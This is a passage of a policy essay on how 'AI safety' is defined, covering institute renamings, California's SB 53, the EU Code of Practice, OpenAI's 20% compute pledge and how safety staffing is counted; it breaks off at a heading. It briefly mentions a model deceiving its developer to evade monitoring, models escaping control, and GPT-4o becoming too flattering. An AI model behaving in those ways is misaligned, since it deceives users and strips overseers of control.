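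Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' loan decisions fair. He guessed that people who worked on bias were broadening every such term to end work on preventing extinction, but offered no evidence of that motive. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should simply say "deepfakes".

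Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the narrow definition was the new one. She said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safe algorithms broadly, and that the British had tried to narrow the idea. Her account fits the history of the work better than the history of the phrase "AI safety", which Yampolskiy and others had used for very advanced machines a decade earlier. She also denied that the broad agenda was partisan, because protecting teenagers' mental health, preventing fraud against older people and limiting surveillance of workers all had some support in both parties.

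### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

When President Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order. In a new order, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to suspend or rescind any work under the old order that stood in the way of American dominance (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's order had covered both civil rights and the reporting duty for dangerous models, so both lost their backing when it was revoked.

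On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

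Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms to people and society through the AI Safety Institute. Both men could be right, if bias had been in the AI Safety Institute's remit but it had never spent much time on it. In that case, the renaming withdrew a commitment but stopped little actual work. That is a smaller loss, though campaigners could have held ministers to the commitment.

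Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was instead dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on biased systems, and through its work on AI assurance. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Those images are a documented harm, and finding them is close to content moderation. Kyle also raised loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

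The focus on "security" therefore included concerns from both communities. The institute kept weapons, uncontrolled models, fraud and child abuse in its remit, but dropped discrimination. Under this remit, a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl made by her classmates is a higher priority than a program that rejects a job applicant because of her race.

American officials went further. NIST sent new instructions to outside scientists working with the US institute, according to a Wired report that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected, and it asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped its mention of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic media, which are among the main technical defences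 against deepfakes.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control was not among those examples, and it is hard to count as "demonstrable" because nobody has yet seen its worst forms.

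Many people had expected something worse than the June announcement. That February, Fortune (2025) had reported fears that layoffs would gut the institute. Writing on behalf of an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

Work on bias may also have survived, at least nominally. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the new emphasis as measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the six new task groups will study the bias and limitations of generative tools, and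 another will study chemical and biological security. But "bias" could now mean a chatbot's political slant as easily as racial discrimination. FedScoop also reports that NIST has never published records of what the consortium has achieved, so the existence of a task group is little evidence that the work will be done.

### Diversion or backlash?

A present-harm advocate can read these events as a diversion from present harms. British ministers set up a summit and then an institute because they were alarmed about frontier AI, and both times they told people worried about bias to look elsewhere. When the institute had to choose its priorities in public, ministers singled out bias as falling outside them. The statement that the institute's work "won't change" would not reassure this advocate, because it suggests that bias never had a real place there.

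The other reading is that politicians attacked the broad label as censorship, and that fear of extinction had little to do with it. Trump in his order and Lutnick in his statement objected to ideology, censorship and regulation. Neither called extinction a more urgent problem than discrimination. NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in the same revision, so it is hard to describe the change as moving resources from one to the other. It looks much more like what the person quoted by Semafor had feared.

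The American events fit the second reading better. They also count against the diversion charge in the United States, because both communities lost ground to the same opponents. The British events fit either reading. An institute that tests whether models can help with weapons had no obvious need to say that it would not focus on "freedom of speech". The statement makes more sense as reassurance to Washington, since it came three days after the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation. Kyle gave a different reason, saying that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

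Even so, these events are weaker evidence against the broad boundary than they appear. The Trump administration opposed work on racial bias under any name and would probably have cut it even if everyone had called it "AI ethics". Calling that work "AI safety" can at most explain the damage to other things associated with it, such as the reporting duty and the phrase "AI safety" itself. The 2024 warning came true for the name but only partly for the work, since tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks continued.

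### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California passed the narrow boundary into law in September 2025. Its Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

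1. given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, set the threshold at 100 people. Halving it to 50 brought in smaller disasters but no new kinds of harm. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the law is not aimed at bias, misinformation or privacy.

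The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate cases. Suppose 60 users kill themselves over a year after a chatbot encourages them to, each in a separate conversation. The number of deaths exceeds the threshold, but there was no single incident, and the chatbot neither helped with weapons nor escaped anyone's control. A lending program that turned away a million people because of their race would not count either.

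The statute uses "safety" in its narrow sense. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The term covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but it would not ordinarily cover a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot.

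SB 53 also bears on the dispute over credit for safety work, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A company might break that rule by citing its moderators as proof that it could control its most powerful model, but probably not by including them in a total called "safety" without mentioning catastrophe. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

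The European Union started with a broader definition. Its AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most advanced general-purpose models, which includes harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can show that they comply. Drafts of the code led to a dispute over discrimination that ran through the spring of 2025.

In the third draft, that March, the drafters put discrimination and privacy on an optional list instead of among the risks that every signatory must assess. A developer had to assess an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination is likely to fail that test, because older and weaker models discriminate too. The drafters thought other laws dealt with it better,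 including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. Against the first, it cites research in which larger models became more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understood the dialect better. It also argues that risk depends on how widely a model is used as well as on its abilities, since many applications may be built on one model and inherit its faults. Against the second, it points out that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them. The platform rules require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model could therefore have to find and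 fix biases it did not create, with little information about the training data.

Developers also had to define what level of each mandatory risk they would treat as unacceptable, but they didn't have to do this for risks on the optional list that they never selected. Outside assessors would check only the risks developers had identified. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), civil society groups added that developers could refuse to tell European firms using their models about risks the developers had chosen not to assess.

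The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out in July. Georgetown University's CSET lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that these include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. Discrimination can therefore still be covered, but only if a developer identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model.

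| | California's SB 53 | Final EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute with civil penalties | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No single casualty figure; developers judge likelihood and severity |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Covered | Always assessed |
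| Manipulation of people | No separate category | Always assessed |
| Discrimination | Outside the definition | Assessed if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

The EU's drafters said they left discrimination off the core list because somebody else was already dealing with it, which is much the same reason the British government gave in 2023 and again in 2025. This is a better argument than the claim that extinction matters more, and it is easier to check. A narrow boundary is only a division of labour if the other body has the power and money to act, and the people harmed lose protection if it has neither. The Center for Democracy and Technology makes a good case that Europe's other laws leave gaps.

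### Federal tests and state lawsuits in 2026

The United States has since divided the work in a similar way, though no one planned it. The federal government examines the most powerful models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

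Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) questions how voluntary the administration's testing framework is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily check which harms the tests cover.

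State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Because Florida is a Republican state, its lawsuit gives some support to Nelson's claim that parts of the broad agenda can win votes in both parties.

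The two tracks reduce the competition for the label. A federal scientist who tests a model's knowledge of viruses does not take time from a state lawyer who investigates a teenager's death. Neither needs a settled definition of "AI safety", because the scientist can rely on national security and the lawyer on what a company told its customers. The diversion charge is weakest where different officials, with separate budgets and powers, handle the two kinds of harm.

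Some harms, however, fit neither federal security testing nor the states' lawsuits. Racial discrimination in hiring is not a national security matter, and suits about harm to users do little for a rejected applicant who may never have used the chatbot that screened her. Loss of control has only an uncertain place in CAISI's work. Federal testers can examine a model before anyone uses it, whereas the states sued after people said they had been hurt. A parent might reasonably ask why the government tests a model for help with chemical weapons before release but leaves its effect on a suicidal child to the courts.

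The competition also continues inside the companies, which must satisfy both kinds of official with one workforce. The lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to spend more on protecting children, but they don't stop it from reporting that money as safety spending. SB 53 penalises misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and the state suits challenge allegedly misleading claims about a product. Neither clearly applies to a company that publishes an accurate total for both kinds of work combined.

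## How the definition changes developers' reported safety effort

An accurate total of safety staff can still mislead. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff. Forty work on alignment, 30 test models for dangerous capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and 60 defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Another 120 moderate content, and the remaining 750 build models and products.

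If only alignment counts as safety, the company's safety share is 4%. With no change in staff, also counting the dangerous-capability testers raises it to 7%, then counting the jailbreak defenders raises it to 13%, and counting the moderators raises it to 25%.

The definition also affects whether the company appears to be improving. If it loses ten alignment researchers and hires 50 moderators, its safety staff grows by 40 under a definition that includes moderators, but shrinks by ten under one that covers only alignment researchers. If, starting again from 1,000, it instead dismisses 60 moderators and changes nothing else, its safety staff shrinks by 60 under the first definition and stays the same under the second.

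| Invented company | At the start | Ten alignment staff leave, 50 moderators join | 60 moderators leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Jailbreak defence | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Content moderation | 120 | 170 | 60 |
| Other technical staff | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| All technical staff | 1,000 | 1,040 | 940 |
| Share, alignment only | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
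| Share, alignment and dangerous-capability tests | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Share, all four groups | 25.0% | 27.9% | 20.2% |

In the first case, the company can announce that its safety share rose from 25% to 27.9%, although it lost a quarter of its alignment team. In the second, it can announce a rise from 4% to 4.3%, although it hired nobody and halved its moderation team. A group's share rises whenever the group grows faster than the whole workforce. In the second case, the alignment team stayed the same size while the moderators' departure shrank the workforce by 6%.

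The company also has some control over the denominator. If the 120 moderators work for an outside contractor, they drop out of both the broad safety count and the total staff. That leaves 880 staff, an alignment share of 4.5% and a broad share of 14.8%. A share can also fall while the work expands. If the company doubles to 2,000 technical staff and its alignment team grows from 40 to 60, the alignment share drops from 4% to 3%. Judging how much work is going into loss of control therefore requires the headcount as well as the percentage. Even the headcount is a poor measure if the researchers have no chips to run experiments on, which was the complaint in the best-documented dispute over a real safety share.

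### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up that researcher's work with vast amounts of computing power ("compute"). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years.

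OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a narrow purpose, the alignment of superintelligent AI. It described this as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias and over-reliance. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's capacity later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected "many teams to contribute" to the work.

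Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Leike, however, wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

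One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 and still had time to keep its promise.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about making future ones safe. A company could make that change without altering its total spending on "safety", so the change would show up only in a separate figure for superintelligence alignment.

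In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators then asked OpenAI whether it still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what the actual percentage was (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their footnotes cited the Superalignment announcement and the Fortune article, so it is clear which pledge they meant. But they had already replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", and the computing power secured by July 2023 with OpenAI's computing resources in general.

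In a letter reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would continue to uphold its safety pledge. He added that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. Altman repeated this in a post on X on 1 August.

| Date | Who described the pledge | 20% of what | For what |
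|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | Computing power secured by then, over four years | Solving superintelligence alignment |
| July 2024 | Five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| July 2024 | Kwon, as NDTV reported | OpenAI's computing resources, over several years | Safety-related research |
| August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

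OpenAI's reply has some support in the 2023 announcement, in which the company pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence and expected several teams to work on it. The claim that OpenAI broke a promise to the Superalignment team is therefore weaker than the claim that it broke a promise about superintelligence. The pledge could cover any team working on that problem, but the announcement treated the safety of current products as separate work, so extending the pledge to every "safety effort" changed its meaning.

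OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of the 20% by type of work, and no public source shows how much of it, if any, went to content moderation. The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was abandoning its pledge, and OpenAI replied that it was keeping it, so it did not need to give one. Moderation could use a lot of computing power, because an automatic filter has to run on every message. That computing power might count toward a pledge about "efforts" but would not count toward one about "research".

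The episode is good evidence that OpenAI broadened a safety commitment after reports that it was not meeting the narrower one, but it is not evidence that the company counted moderation towards the total. OpenAI did not impose the broader wording on the senators, who had used much of it themselves.

In August 2026, Constantin reported a different 20% figure, the approximate compute overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). Constantin also reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and was adding new safety monitoring, measures OpenAI had announced the day before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works, alongside alignment research and better security.

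This figure is the overhead of monitoring and has no stated connection with the 2023 pledge. A 20% overhead is about 17% of the new total, since it adds 20 units to every 100. Under Altman's wording, however, OpenAI could presumably count the monitoring towards the pledge and come close to meeting it without giving alignment researchers any more chips. Under the 2023 wording, it could count the monitoring only if that helped to solve how to align superintelligence.

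OpenAI uses the word "safety" broadly elsewhere too. Its *Safety* news section lists a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026, near a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from 30 October. This is unlikely to mislead anyone because each headline describes its own item, whereas a single percentage doesn't show readers what kinds of work it includes.

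### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute has tried to get separate numbers for different kinds of safety work. It surveys AI companies and publishes their answers alongside the grades it gives them. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked each company about teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research. It asked companies to distinguish "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research" and to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each team, counting each person only once.

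The question's examples of immediate product safety are preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers, which are automatic filters. Its examples of forward-looking research are creating misbehaving models to study them, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model.

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition returned the survey. OpenAI listed eight projects and sub-teams and named two leaders. Anthropic listed four kinds of team, and Meta listed two teams. None of the three gave a number or separated the two kinds of work as the question had asked. No answer from Google DeepMind appears. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported "10+" for its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety.

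The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) contain answers to the same question.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Areas of work, no number | Projects and leaders, no number | Projects and leaders, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey answers | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
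| Google DeepMind | No survey answers | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Meta | No survey answers | No survey answers | Teams, no number |
| xAI | Three people in one team, one in another | No answer to this question | No survey answers |
| Z.ai | Confidential | "20~30" in three teams | "10+" in one team |

Z.ai's reported safety staff fell by at least a third within a year, if "10+" means fewer than about 14, but the two figures cover different teams. The December figure covered the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable product, so some of those people were probably making the model more helpful as well as safer. The company declined to describe the teams' scope. The 2026 figure covers only the Safety Center. Z.ai's published answers are consistent with its having lost staff, reorganised them or answered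 more strictly.

xAI's answer in July 2025 was the most precise, and it still does not separate the two kinds of work. One person worked on product safety. The other three divided their time between fundamental research and improvements such as jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, so the number doing forward-looking research was somewhere between zero and three full-time posts.

The question's categories are also open to argument. It counts training on human feedback as immediate product safety, though many researchers would call it alignment. It mentions tests for dangerous capabilities as technical safety research but does not give them as an example of either kind, so the invented company could put its 30 testers under either heading. The question was designed to find out about research and covers only researchers and research engineers. Even a complete answer would leave out most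 people who review reports and close accounts, so it could not show how large a company's moderation effort is.

### The foundation's billions

The same survey asks whether each company has a plan for ensuring that the AGI it is trying to build will remain "controllable, safe and beneficial". In July 2025, OpenAI answered with a link to an explanation of its approach. In December it added that its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial $25 billion commitment to two areas: health and curing disease, and "technical solutions to AI resilience".

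OpenAI's 2026 answer is much fuller. It starts with published alignment research, such as work on training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour, and then returns to the $25 billion. In March, the foundation had promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months. AI resilience would be "a core focus area", led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The money would support independent testing, foundational safety research and stronger industry standards, among other things. The link for the industry standards leads to a Common Sense Media press release about the launch of a youth AI safety institute.

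This is the closest example in these documents of what the safety-credit charge describes. Research into how chatbots affect teenagers could save lives, and the Future of Life Institute itself notes the growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies. But this research is not part of a plan for controlling a machine more capable than people, and curing disease has even less to do with such a plan. OpenAI did not break down either the $25 billion or the $1 billion by purpose. The $1 billion is about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026, so a breakdown could change any comparison of who funds what.

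OpenAI did describe the foundation's money as a complement to its own research, name health as a separate area and supply the link, so a careful reader can see what the answer contains. But a legislative assistant compiling a table of companies' plans for controlling AGI may well write "$25 billion" in OpenAI's row.

### Counts from outside

The largest developers won't give numbers, so outsiders have tried to estimate them. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a sample of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke gave the titles to Google's Gemini, which estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else. Finke then estimated how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

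The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke admitted that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as ever while the staff who build products such as its coding tool publish more. The companies' statistical uncertainty ranges also overlapped or nearly did.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found larger problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share even though that science has little to do with building more powerful chatbots. The same commenter thought public data could not show how much of the companies' research is safety, because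 they keep most of their work on leading models' capabilities secret.

A developer can appear more focused on safety by withholding its capabilities research. Suppose it writes 20 papers on safety and 80 on capabilities in a year. If it publishes all of them, safety makes up 20% of its published papers. If it withholds 60 of the capabilities papers, that share rises to 50%, even though it has done no more safety research.

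Finke's count also depends on an unwritten definition of safety. Gemini classified each publication as safety or not from its title alone, so a post on protecting teenagers might or might not count. One commenter applied a much stricter standard that would put the safety share at zero for all three companies, arguing that none of them does any safety work that could prevent human extinction.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested, as a rough estimate, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson compared "safety-oriented roles" with the money going into more powerful systems. But Olson's reasons for alarm include AI's errors and its effects on mental health, which are matters for product-safety staff at least as much as for alignment researchers.

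The number of safety staff a developer reports can depend heavily on whether content moderators count. A hypothetical company with 250 safety staff under a broad definition that includes moderators might have only about 40 if the definition covers only alignment researchers.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a larger number because it counts a different group. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The count covers organisations across the whole field, including non-profits and universities, that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. A commenter thought it missed dozens of organisations. The estimate shows how small the catastrophic-risk community is, but not what fraction of any developer's staff belongs to it.

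The most detailed outside count covers published research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. After dividing credit for joint papers among institutions, they found that such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

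Strauss and colleagues used a broad definition that included technical and policy research on reducing harm from AI or making models more reliable, both before and after release. A 2024 mapping of developers' research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was narrower. According to Strauss and colleagues, it included only technical research on safety before deployment. They found a broadly similar shift in emphasis, but the two studies are not fully independent because Strauss and colleagues' study reused part of the institute's dataset.

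Including moderation in the definition of safety adds few papers to the companies' total. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their entire database, and removing them would change the total by about a third of one percent. Moderators mostly handle cases and run systems instead of writing papers. Counting moderation may therefore double a company's safety share of staff while hardly changing its safety share of publications.

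They argue nearly the opposite of the safety-credit charge, that companies publish too little about harms from AI products already in use. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, and only about 4% of all their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The companies had eight papers on misinformation, while the universities had 53. Only six company papers covered sycophancy, persuasion and similar effects on users, and none was about addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

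Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, by which they mean the influence of concern about extinction on what companies study. The second explanation is a version of the diversion charge, applied inside the companies. Their counts are consistent with it, but commercial incentives could also explain them. Companies facing lawsuits have a reason not to publish research on how their products harm people, whatever they believe about extinction.

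Including "alignment" can also inflate a count of safety research. Strauss and colleagues classify fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment, and point out that this applied work helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. A large number of alignment papers may therefore partly reflect efforts to improve a commercial chatbot.

| Outside count | What it counts | What qualifies as safety | Main result |
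|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Publications of three developers | Whatever Gemini judged to be safety from the title | Share rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic |
| Olson | People | Safety-oriented roles | Perhaps one planeload |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Full-time posts across the field | AGI safety research, governance and advocacy | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical |
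| Strauss and colleagues | Papers from five companies and six universities | Reducing harm or improving reliability, before and after release | 16% of companies' papers, 12% of universities' |

These results don't contradict one another, because each measures something different. For example, the 16% of papers is not a rough guide to staff or money, because a company could publish one safety paper in six while assigning one employee in 50 to safety research.

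### Moderation prevents real harm

Many people who work in trust and safety would object to calling moderation "padding". A filter that stops a boy from making a nude picture of a classmate protects a particular girl from a particular harm, which is more than most alignment researchers can yet claim for their work. The 60 moderators the invented company dismissed were doing useful work, so a definition that makes the company look better for dismissing them has a serious fault.

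Moderation and work on catastrophic risk also overlap more than the invented company's four groups suggest. The Future of Life Institute's survey question gives safety classifiers as an example of immediate product safety, but the same publication's main findings list Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" among companies' constructive attempts at existential safety. These filters screen users' messages and the model's replies, and Anthropic developed them largely to block help with weapons. The same technique can serve either purpose, depending on what the developer trains the filter to catch.

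Product protection can also prepare a company for more serious failures. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its ability to respond to AI emergencies, the company said it could withdraw a model worldwide and restore an earlier version. It had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. A company that found a model deceiving its developers would also want a tested way to do this.

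These are good reasons to pay for moderation and to include it under a broad definition of AI safety, but they do not answer the safety-credit charge. A company with 240 excellent moderators and ten alignment researchers is protecting its users well but has done little to prepare for losing control of a future model, and a safety share of 25% would not reveal that. Similarly, a parent who reads that a company has doubled its alignment team learns nothing about how the company handles a suicidal teenager.

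Developers can misstate how much they work on catastrophic risks without being dishonest, because some of that work also addresses present harms. If a team builds filters that catch both sexual images of children and instructions for making a virus, counting all of the work as catastrophic-risk work overstates the total, and counting none of it understates it.

### Reporting by category

Developers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing a breakdown as well as the total. If the invented company released its full staff table every year, a reader could calculate the safety share under either definition and would see that the alignment team had lost ten people or the moderation team had lost 60. The present-harm and catastrophic-risk communities could use the figures without first agreeing on what "safety" means.

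Categories based on purpose would work better than ones based on technique. Suppose that, of the invented company's 60 jailbreak defenders, 20 work on weapons and cyberattacks, 25 on fraud and sexual images, and 15 on methods that help with all of these. The company could then report 90 people working on catastrophic risks (40 in alignment, 30 testers and 20 defenders), or 105 if it included the shared group. The resulting range of 9% to 10.5% is more informative than the 4% or the 25%, and closer to what the catastrophic-risk community usually means by safety.

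The figures would have to cover contractors, or a company could change its moderation total by outsourcing the work. They would also have to separate research from routine operation. Computing power would need to be included, because a headcount alone would have made the Superalignment team look better supported than it was. A figure for computing power needs to state the total it is a share of and the period it covers. OpenAI's pledge stated both, but according to Kahn's source, nobody explained to the team how to turn them into an annual allocation.

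Companies can object that such figures would reveal their plans to competitors. That objection deserves some weight, and Z.ai at first refused to answer the survey, citing confidentiality. But it later gave approximate numbers, and xAI gave exact ones. A company that did not want to reveal its exact staffing could report a range, such as 50 to 100 people working on loss of control, which would probably be of little use to a competitor.

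Relabelling is a more serious problem. A company under pressure to show more alignment staff could count its jailbreak defenders among them, reasonably arguing that they train models to behave as intended. David Krueger's history of how "alignment" came to mean making a model do what people ask suggests that companies could do this in good faith. Short descriptions of each team's projects would help, as would requiring companies that change their categories to recalculate the previous year's figures. An independent auditor could check whether the categories assigned to a sample of staff match the work they did.

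Even an accurate breakdown of safety staff would measure effort, not results. Forty alignment researchers might make a breakthrough or achieve nothing, and a company could automate its moderation and protect users better with half the staff. If companies were judged on these figures, they would also have a reason to hire people just to raise the count. Breakdowns can show that a team exists, whether it is growing and whether it has the resources to do its job, but they cannot show that a model is safe.

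The main obstacle is that the companies with the most to disclose have not done so voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute has asked the industry its question in three successive editions, and each time OpenAI described its teams without giving a number. A legislature could require an answer, but it would have to ask more precisely than the senators did in 2024. Because a promise to devote 20% to "safety" would not show how the computing power was divided, they might have asked for the separate percentages of all the computing power OpenAI had used since July 2023 that went to aligning systems smarter than people, preventing catastrophic misuse, protecting users of current products, and running filters on those users' messages.

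Separate figures would also be easier to enforce. If a company reported that 90 people worked on catastrophic risks and 50 of them turned out to be reviewing spam, California would have a much stronger case under SB 53 than if the company had reported only a combined safety total.

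## How ratings and benchmarks turn the definition into a score

Developers don't publish breakdowns of their safety work, so anyone comparing them has to rely largely on outside ratings and on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models. The designer of a rating decides which harms to include and how much each one counts, and those choices amount to a definition of AI safety, even if nobody wrote it down.

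### The AI Safety Index

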